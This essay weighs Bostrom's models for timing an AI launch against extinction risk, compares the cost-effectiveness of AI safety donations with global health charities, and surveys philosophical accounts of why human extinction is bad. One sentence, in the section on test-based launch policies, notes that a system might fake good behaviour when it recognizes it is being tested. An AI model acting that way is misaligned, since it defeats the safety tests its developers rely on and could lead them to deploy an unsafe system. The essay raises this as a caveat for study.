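If launching AI now carries a 50% risk of extinction and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points. In the model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points to each person's chance of dying and is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year of waiting lowers it by just under two points but adds about two points through deaths during the year, so launching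 is then better.

The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Highest risk at which to launch | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1% |

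If safety research is very productive, a short wait is enough. The longest delays are best when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. If research achieves almost nothing, there is little reason to wait unless the risk is extremely high. That explains the uncomfortable result in the left-hand column, where people should accept a 50% chance of extinction immediately because waiting would barely improve their odds.

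Bostrom's assumption about the death rate makes these delays too short. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean almost 550,000 deaths a day, over three times the number he cites. Most deaths among people alive today are decades away, so fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than his model implies. With the actual death rate of 0.8%, the best delay in the example rises from 9 years to 19, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay is probably somewhat shorter than 19 years.

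Bostrom adds other considerations one at a time. For the same example, with his 2.5% death rate, his formulas give:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3% annual discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also making life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also giving extra years diminishing value | about 8 years | 21% |

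Discounting future years favors waiting because most of the benefit comes in the distant future, while an early death takes away the years that count most. A better life after launch favors hurrying, but even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay in this example would be more than three years, because launching too early lowers the chance of ever enjoying it.

People are more cautious about gambling with their lives if each extra year is worth less to them than the last. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses health-economics research to estimate how quickly extra years lose their value, and he finds a fairly mild effect. On the same estimate, without discounting, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls only from 97% to about 93%.

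### Why might a late pause be better than an early one?

The pace of safety research may vary over time. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

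If this is right, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before putting it into full use. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the early stage so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

Developers can use safety tests to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time research lowers the risk by a fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The test can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because the system usually passes in both cases. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and to keep working after repeated failures. For systems that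 start out fairly safe, this usually means launching within a year or two.

Such a policy works only if developers act on the test results and the system doesn't fake good behavior when it recognizes that it's being tested. Otherwise, the policy could lead developers to launch an unsafe system early.

The case for a late pause also assumes that the danger comes at launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead considers AI that can cause a catastrophe at any point in its development. Each advance to a stronger model carries some risk, as does each month that an existing model is in use. A pause stops the advances, but the existing model stays dangerous. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later model, so early research can be worth more than late research unless late research is much more productive.

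Gan's main scenario tests whether a regulator can guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the deadline is 30 months. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, closing that gap would take at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

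One workable policy is to do safety research first and then develop the AI at the original speed. The company can catch up because its computing power keeps growing while it waits. After a year it has four times as much, so it can repeat the original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose least under this policy when the initial safety research lasts seven and a half months. They then lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. Gan doesn't count the deaths that the delay might cause, so the model doesn't show whether people alive today would gain overall.

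### Who gains from waiting?

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year. For that person, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by even a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who expects to die within months has almost nothing to gain from waiting. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

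Bostrom considers one view that favors a later launch. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a tragedy but that living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, an early launch mainly endangers the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, and offers the old much less. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people value old age less mainly because of illness and loneliness, which advanced AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

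### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and assumes that a single decision-maker can freely choose the launch date. A real pause might come too early, drive research into secret military programs or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Calling for a pause could also have good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

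He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, though with more danger of becoming permanent or requiring oppressive enforcement. He also suggests that the US and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that both comply.

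The mathematician Olle Häggström considers these disclaimers inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself able to promote a reckless policy and then, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom has said that he would not argue that this view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. Exploring such a view is a reasonable purpose for a philosophy paper. But the abstract and conclusion present the surgery comparison as *the* right way to think about superintelligence, and a reader could easily take it for Bostrom's overall judgment.

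### Do people want what the model assumes?

Häggström also doubts that most people share the preferences in Bostrom's models. If they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Separately, he objects that Bostrom never mentions asking for their consent.

Someone who refused a 1% risk of death for a chance to live 1,400 years would have to value that life at barely 1% more than an ordinary one, or care about something other than their own lifespan. Häggström thinks many people care about other things, including future generations. Bostrom accepts this, but argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because the young want their parents and grandparents to live to see the benefits while the old want their grandchildren to be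 safe.

Concern for people who are not yet born doesn't cancel out in this way, and even a little of it changes the results. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% annual progress, suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations. With Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. They wouldn't have to be longtermists to make that choice, since a tenth of one's life expectancy is a limited sacrifice.

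Bostrom replied to critics that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This is probably true, but a government can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether any future people exist.

### Is a 97% risk to everyone like killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says we can interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. One reader objected that the model then treats two very different choices as equally good: a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second horrifying, but the first seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

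Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy. It doesn't show that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models include more of what matters. He also suggested that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also care about how unequal the results are, not just whether everyone had the same chance.

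The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress helps only if launching a system with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone counts as allowing progress. That is doubtful, because the people who launch it know the risk and impose it on everyone else.

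Jones points out the same feature in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population like a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that the acceptable risk would be lower if they are right.

### Would AI really extend life so quickly?

All of these results depend on what superintelligence would do for people's health. The 1,400-year figure assumes that it would end aging and that everyone would benefit. If the treatments reached only rich countries, or only the owners of the technology, most of the world would face the risk without getting the benefit. Some critics add that a badly run or unequal AI future could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to rule everyone else. Bostrom's models include only outcomes in which people die or have lives worth living.

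Other critics question whether superintelligence is the only route to longer lives. Ordinary biotechnology might slow aging within a few decades, and people frozen after death through cryonics might be revived later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to delay AI longer. He noted that few people choose cryonics and that research on aging has moved slowly so far. His paper shows how the best delay changes if death rates fall before AI is launched, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

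In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

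## Would a donor who ignores future generations still put AI risk first?

A donor has to ask whether making AI safer is the best use of their money. A donor who counts only people alive today can compare causes by cost per life saved. This test is harder to pass than the government's, because AI safety has to save lives at a lower cost than the best charities in the world.

### Why is a charity harder to beat than a government test?

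The US Department of Transportation is willing to pay up to $14.2 million to prevent one death. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* puts the British government's usual limit for saving a life at about $1 million. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), the charity evaluator's four most highly recommended programs saved lives in 2022–2024 at average costs ranging from $3,500 each for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bednets. At those costs, the $14.2 million that the department would pay to save one American could save more than 2,500 people in poor countries.

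In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains why the gap is so wide. Almost nobody in a rich country dies of contaminated water, so the remaining ways to save lives there are expensive. Todd also estimates that poor people in rich countries have more than 20 times the income of the poorest people elsewhere, so he expects the same money to do about 20 times as much good abroad. Choosing the best health programs might multiply the effect by another five.

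A $10 billion AI program has to lower extinction risk by about 0.0015 percentage points to pass Shulman and Thornley's cautious test for government spending. To save lives as cheaply as bednets, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.023 points, or 15 times as much, which would save an expected 1.8 million lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $10 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 points, which falls between the two thresholds. At that rate, saving a life costs $12,500, so the program would easily pass the government test but do less than half as much good as spending the same money on bednets.

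### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland, who later modeled Anthropic's training delay, made the comparison in 2022 in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. Several popular posts had argued or implied that existential risk would be a priority even for people who gave no weight to future generations. Scott Alexander's had briefly compared it with global health charities, but Lifland doubted its assumption about how much risk $30 million could remove. He compared a wider range of causes, using rough figures:

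| Cause | Cost per life saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | A proposed fund's target: 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion |
| AI | $375 | An old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk |
| Farm animal welfare | $450 | An estimate that it does about ten times as much good as global health |
| Biological risks | $1,000 | A published estimate of about $104,000, which Lifland thought far too cautious |
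| Nuclear war | $1,250 | A 40% chance of a war that kills five billion, with 1% of the risk removed for $25 billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

For AI, Lifland assumed that the extra spending would last 30 years and cost $3 billion in total. Removing 1% of Ord's 10% risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive. Dividing $3 billion by eight million gives $375 per life.

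On these figures, AI safety is 12 times as good as global health. But Lifland called the two roughly equal, because many of the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He concluded that *strongly* prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money pays for much of the work on AI safety, objected that being "merely" 4 to 20 times better was hardly an argument against AI safety. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser said he would agree if the figures were right, but he thought the projects available for funding achieved substantially less than the AI estimate assumed.

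Muehlhauser's doubt is enough to change the ranking. The $375 figure is based on the assumption that a dollar reduces the risk 33 times as much as Greaves and MacAskill assume, and nobody has measured which estimate is closer to the truth.

The $125 to $1,250 figure has a different problem, which is that it rests on a target and not on evidence of what can be achieved for the money. A commenter pointed out that the target began as an answer to how much effective altruists *should* be willing to pay for a 0.01% reduction in risk. Similarly, a proposal that GiveWell fund only programs that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that any such programs exist. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.01% of eight billion people is 800,000, and $100 million divided by 800,000 is $125.

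Linch, who had proposed the fund, replied that the numbers came from how much money longtermists had and how they might sensibly divide it. Linch said much of the thinking took an afternoon, followed by a few days of less careful adjustment, whereas GiveWell has spent years on its analyses. Some of the projects Linch liked best would help civilization recover after a catastrophe but would not save most of the people alive today.

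### Would farm animals come first?

A donor who ignores future people may still care about animals. Todd describes a campaign that spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and credits it with sparing around a billion hens from cages. That is roughly 12 hens per dollar, or 65,000 hens for the cost of saving one life with bednets.

Whether 65,000 hens matter more than one child depends on how much a hen's suffering counts. Lifland's $450 figure is based on an estimate that weighs animals by their number of neurons, which one commenter considered close to the lowest plausible weight. The commenter thought that for someone who ignored future people, work against factory farming might do 10 to 1,000 times as much good as work on existential risk. Another commenter pointed out that human extinction would also end factory farming, so counting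 animals could make preventing extinction look worse.

However, the strictest person-affecting view nearly eliminates the case for these campaigns. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and companies usually change the housing for the next flock instead of moving their current hens, so most of the animals that benefit don't exist yet when the donor gives. GiveWell's charities largely avoid this problem, because most of the children they protect over the next year or two have already been born.

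### People who would have died anyway

The same view reduces the value of preventing an extinction that might happen decades from now. Lifland counted all eight billion people as potential victims, even though the risk estimate he used covered a century. Many of them would have died of something else before a catastrophe came, and a commenter objected that counting them all made existential risk work look too cheap.

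People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the danger is spread evenly over 100 years, an average of about 40% of them would still be alive when a catastrophe happened. Correcting for this raises Lifland's figure for AI from $375 to about $940 per life. Those still alive would also be older and have fewer years to lose. But if a catastrophe happened within ten years, more than 90% of today's people would still be alive, so the correction matters much less to someone who expects dangerous AI soon.

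Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, avoided most of this problem by considering the risk in a single year:

1. If all 7.6 billion people then alive had died at once, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.
2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so it is 0.01% in any one year.
3. Spending $1 billion removes about a hundredth of that year's risk.
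4. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, the spending saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation.

Lewis's model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. But $1 billion divided by 330,000 years is only about $3,000 per year. The model probably averaged the cost per year across many possible cases, including some where the money achieves very little and each year costs an enormous amount, which would explain the higher figure. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use the $3,000 figure, which comes to about $100,000 for each person saved.

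Either figure is good value by rich-country standards. Todd notes that Britain's National Health Service will pay over $30,000 for a year of healthy life. But the best global health programs are far cheaper. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now expects its health grants to save a healthy year for about $100. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is "a good buy" for someone with a person-affecting view but probably not the best one, and added that we should be suspicious if it were.

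He also thought his assumptions were cautious. Someone who accepted Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI and kept everything else the same would calculate a cost of about $300 per year of life, three times that of the health grants.

### Todd's reply

Todd agreed with Lifland that putting existential risk first probably depends on caring about future people. His main reason was that the cost of reducing risk will rise as budgets grow. In a newsletter he quoted in his reply, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation. At $5 million per life, the US government could pay up to $16.5 trillion for that. The same cut would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities only if it cost less than $234 billion, about 1/70 as much.

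With eight billion people and GiveWell's current figures, the limit is $280–440 billion. Todd suggested that the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more. Here is what those prices imply, with a third point added on the assumption that the cost rises tenfold again:

| Reduction in risk | Cost | Cost per life | Compared with GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|---|
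| First percentage point | $10 billion | $125 | 28–44 times better |
| Second | $100 billion | $1,250 | 3–4 times better |
| Third | $1 trillion | $12,500 | 2–4 times worse |

At these prices, AI safety would stay ahead until the world had spent more than $100 billion on it. But Todd wrote in a later comment that someone who ignored future people would probably be wrong to donate to reducing existential risk, given diminishing returns and the fragility of the estimates. So he evidently didn't rely on his own $10 billion figure, and the fragility of the estimates must be the main reason for his conclusion.

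His conclusion that "moderate weight" on the future is enough to rank AI safety first is easier to defend. At $12,500 per life, GiveWell's charities do 2.3 to 3.6 times as much good for people alive today as AI safety does. A donor who valued all later generations together at three times the present one would rank AI safety first. At Lewis's figure of $100,000 per life, later generations would have to count for up to 28 times as much as the present one. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population is more than 10,000 times the present population, so a donor could discount the future very heavily and still put AI safety ahead of bednets.

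### What does the next dollar achieve?

In his 2021 newsletter, Todd estimated that spending on the top priorities for reducing existential risk was under $300 million a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, whose spending adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums include some double counting and leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety work.

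More than half of the money comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected this year. One grant, to a new alignment research organization called Resolution, was for $160 million.

Todd's best guess was that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending reduces the risk by the same amount. The next dollar achieves half as much each time annual spending doubles. If Lifland's $375 was right at $300 million a year, the cost per life is now about $2,300, still below GiveWell's $3,500 to $5,500. It would reach that range if spending rose to $2.8–4.4 billion a year, which could happen soon. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, says dozens of philanthropists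 hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years. Todd's $300 million also covered risks other than AI, so AI safety spending has grown by more than this calculation assumes.

Returns might not fall so smoothly. Researchers can now study far more capable systems than they could in 2021, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. The recruitment post estimates that a new grantmaker would direct at least $30 million in the first year, money that might otherwise go unspent. One reader doubted this and named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some good groups could put more money to use, but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, while others were still waiting for review. A small donor may do a lot of good by finding and funding a group that is waiting for review, but much less by funding one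 that a well-informed funder has already judged to be below its standard.

The next dollar is also losing value in global health. Coefficient Giving explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it raised the allocation from $175 million because it expects much more money to become available. It also halved the good it requires from each dollar of its health grants. GiveWell has lowered its minimum from eight times the value of giving cash to very poor people to six times (GiveWell, 2026), so a program that just meets the minimum now does a quarter less good per dollar than before. If returns are logarithmic, the tripling of AI safety spending since 2025 would have cut the value of the next dollar there by more than two thirds.

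GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough", even though it can draw on randomized trials. The estimates for AI safety are much rougher, and the gap between $2,300 and $5,500 is too small to support a confident ranking.

### How 80,000 Hours came to focus on AI

Todd's organization, 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers and once put global health first. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that it had narrowed its main focus to helping people navigate the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. On its current strategy page, 80,000 Hours (2026) explains that it made this choice because it considers dangers from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". The dangers it lists are AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological weapons made with AI.

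80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and Todd's history of its search shows how future generations came to affect its ranking. He compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if you consider only the present, but vastly worse if you also count the million generations that might live over the next 100 million years. This reasoning led the organization to focus on existential risks rather than on every disaster that might kill billions.

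So 80,000 Hours' focus on AI is not evidence that concern for people alive today is enough to put AI first. Comparing costs per life saved would also miss most of what it fears from an extreme concentration of power, which might kill few people. But career advice doesn't have to follow the ranking for donations. If money is plentiful and skilled people are scarce, a donor might do the most good by funding bednets, while someone with the right skills might do more by working on AI safety.

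### Is it honest to leave out the future?

If AI safety comes first because of concern for future people, an advocate who mentions only the danger to people alive today leaves out an important premise. Lifland thought this omission was somewhat dishonest. He was suspicious of the argument that people should work on AI risk whether they care about future generations or don't care about them at all.

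He objected most when the audience was considering a career in the field, because he wanted them to have coherent reasons for working in it. He was less sure about donors, and even less sure about policymakers. He accepted that people can think society should do more about existential risk without relying on longtermism, but he thought an honest adviser might need some longtermism to strongly recommend that a particular person devote a career to it.

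Replying to Lifland, Alexander doubted that cost estimates had much influence on how people decide. He argued that an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not calculate years of healthy life. The effective altruism movement's own spending didn't match Lifland's figures either, since at the time it spent more on global health than on AI and animals combined. Alexander described his own longtermism as little more than a sense that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that Alexander's original post had left out exactly this view.

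Todd preferred to begin with the possibility of a catastrophe soon, because he considered it the most important message and the one people receive best. He would mention future generations a few steps later as a further reason. This order seems fair if the advocate is asking for more government spending, since the present-people argument can support that request whatever the advocate's motives. But an advocate who tells someone that AI safety is the *best* use of their money or career is comparing it with other causes, and should mention future generations before that person decides. Otherwise a donor who doesn't share the concern for future generations may give up saving lives with bednets for a reason they would have rejected.

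## What other moral reasons are there to prevent extinction?

Alexander's sense that extinction would be "extra bad" is hard to explain. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that in that case others will outlive them. One explanation for why that matters is the number of good lives still to come, which leads to the future-value argument. Other explanations give extinction extra weight without adding up those lives.

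### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Todd's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who included peace as a third outcome. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he expected most people to think the opposite.

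Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the basic question or to one of four variations:

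- The victims were zebras.
- The catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.
- A short text asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and noted that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.
- Humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran parts of it with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many judged extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the second difference was greater.

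| Version | Britain | US | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently. Counting everyone in each British group, the figures fall from 23%, 50% and 77% to 19%, 39% and 67%. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them.

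Judging extinction uniquely bad in this experiment requires a much weaker view than strong longtermism. The first difference is the death of 80% of humanity, and the second is the death of the other 20% plus the loss of the future. If every death counts equally, someone who thinks the second difference is greater must think losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60% of humanity, or about 4.8 billion people, which is fewer than one more generation would contain. Someone who thinks the first difference is greater could still think extinction is somewhat worse than the deaths it involves.

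*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in its American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad, while fewer than 10% thought it would be good. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

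The median American put the chance of extinction at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. The researchers then surveyed 1,000 Americans and asked some of them to first consider the death of a city of one million people. The median chance of human extinction required for top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, yet these participants didn't give extinction any more priority over other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value didn't change priorities either. The surveys date from 2022 to 2024 and asked about extinction from any cause, so opinions about AI today may differ.

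When asked why extinction would be bad, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Philosophers have developed versions of all three reasons.

### Children and the next few generations

Concern for children and grandchildren extends to future people, but only those born fairly soon. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if AI killed everyone 20 years from now, around 2.6 billion of the dead would be people who don't exist yet. They don't count on a strict person-affecting view, but someone can think that killing a teenager born in 2030 would be terrible without thinking that anyone had a duty to create that teenager.

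Someone might also care about generations that extinction would prevent, but less and less as they become more distant. Suppose all generations are the same size and each matters a fraction *w* as much as the one before. All later generations together then count for w + w² + w³ and so on, or w/(1 − w) times as much as the present one:

- If w is one half, they count for as much as the present generation.
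- If w is three quarters, they count for three times as much.
- If w is nine tenths, they count for nine times as much.

The middle case is roughly equivalent to discounting at 1% a year, assuming 30-year generations. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about what the spending achieves, it would be enough to put AI safety ahead of bednets without involving trillions of lives.

The weakness of this view is that declining concern looks as arbitrary as pure time preference. Parents can answer that love for their own family naturally fades with distance. That answer doesn't apply directly to governments, but a government could act on its citizens' concern by counting their altruistic willingness to pay.

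### Does the value of our lives depend on later generations?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. He expects a similar reaction if everyone became infertile, even though nobody would die early. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. People can value things while knowing that they will die, but the imminent end of humanity would make this far harder.

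On this account, future people matter because they carry on what we value, and a trillion of them need not matter more than a few billion. Scheffler's argument could still give extinction great weight, because it concerns the value of much of what people do now. It applies less directly to a sudden AI catastrophe, because nobody would have time to despair. A defender can reply that half-finished cancer research fails to achieve its purpose whether or not the researchers know that extinction is coming.

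A harder problem is that humanity will eventually die out anyway, and few people find their work pointless for that reason. Scheffler discusses this using the example of the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. If a distant end doesn't trouble us, his argument supports wanting humanity to last for a good while but not for a billion years, which is still a reason to prevent extinction this century.

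Ord adds reasons that look to the past. He draws on the 18th-century writer Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. About 10,000 generations have passed on what they built, and Ord thinks this can give us a special reason not to be the generation that breaks the chain. Breaking it would be the same loss however many people would have lived later. He is inclined to call anyone moved by this a longtermist, though it doesn't require *strong* longtermism. One difficulty is that the dead can't benefit from our loyalty, and another is that some people may not feel any. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted humanity's adventure to continue, but in 1978 he treated this as a personal preference, and such a preference gives people who don't share it no reason to make sacrifices.

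### Is humanity valuable in itself?

Ord sees humanity as something to preserve, and Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explains how that differs from wanting more happy people. Frick compares two reasons for ensuring humanity's survival. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. Similarly, a person can want elephants to survive without wanting as many elephants as possible.

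Frick's second answer doesn't count future lives, so it suits people who think that creating a happy person is morally neutral. But the economist and philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. Here is a simple case:

1. In world A, two people each have a well-being of 6.
2. World B adds a third person at 1. If adding people is neutral, A is not better than B.
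3. In world C, the same three people are all at 5. C is better than B, because total well-being is higher and everyone is equal.
4. If A were better than C, it would also have to be better than B, which contradicts step 2. So A is not better than C, although both of the original people are worse off in C.

The same reasoning could excuse an AI takeover that killed everyone alive but created enough flourishing machines.

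Even if humanity has final value, that doesn't settle how much it is worth or how many people have to survive. If a hostile AI kept a few thousand people in a reserve, humanity would arguably still exist. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival means. She observes that many people seem to think of humanity as "some corporate entity", separate from the individuals who belong to it.

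In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that losing a utopia seems terrible in a way that losing a dystopia doesn't, even though a big enough dystopia could contain more happiness overall. This counts against the view that extinction is bad because of the total happiness lost, and it fits the large effect of the very good future in the experiments.

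### What is wrong with extinction for a contractualist?

Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only reasons that individuals have on their own behalf count. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, uses this theory to assess four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

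- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilization would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- People would suffer psychological trauma.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who are never born have no complaint and the loss of civilization is not a complaint on any individual's behalf. Causing extinction with AI would be very wrong, because it would kill billions of people against their will. But if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction need not be wrong. Her account suits a defender of the present-people argument, but it gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths and distress it causes.

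Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns and Frick too quickly deny that possible people can have claims. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that existence can be good for a person without being *better* for that person than never existing. If so, possible people might have a claim to exist, though a weaker one than an existing person's claim to be helped.

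### Is there a stable position short of strong longtermism?

Someone can consistently think that extinction is worse than eight billion deaths and still reject strong longtermism, as long as the extra loss stays limited however many people might live later. Scheffler's, Ord's and Frick's reasons can all be limited in this way, and so can concern for future generations that shrinks the later they live.

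A fixed weight also protects this position from Pascal's muggings about extinction. Suppose extinction is 100 times as bad as killing everyone alive, and so as bad as 800 billion deaths. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing it is then worth less than a thousandth of a life, even if people could go on to settle many more galaxies.

But none of these reasons determines how much extra weight extinction should get. Kosonen's donor, whose $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion, would save 0.8 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from bednets. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone, the AI safety donation is worth 1.6 lives, which is still less than bednets. If it is ten times as bad, the donation is worth 8 lives, which is far more than bednets. People who call extinction "extra bad" need to decide how much worse it is before they can rank causes.

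### May anyone impose this risk without consent?

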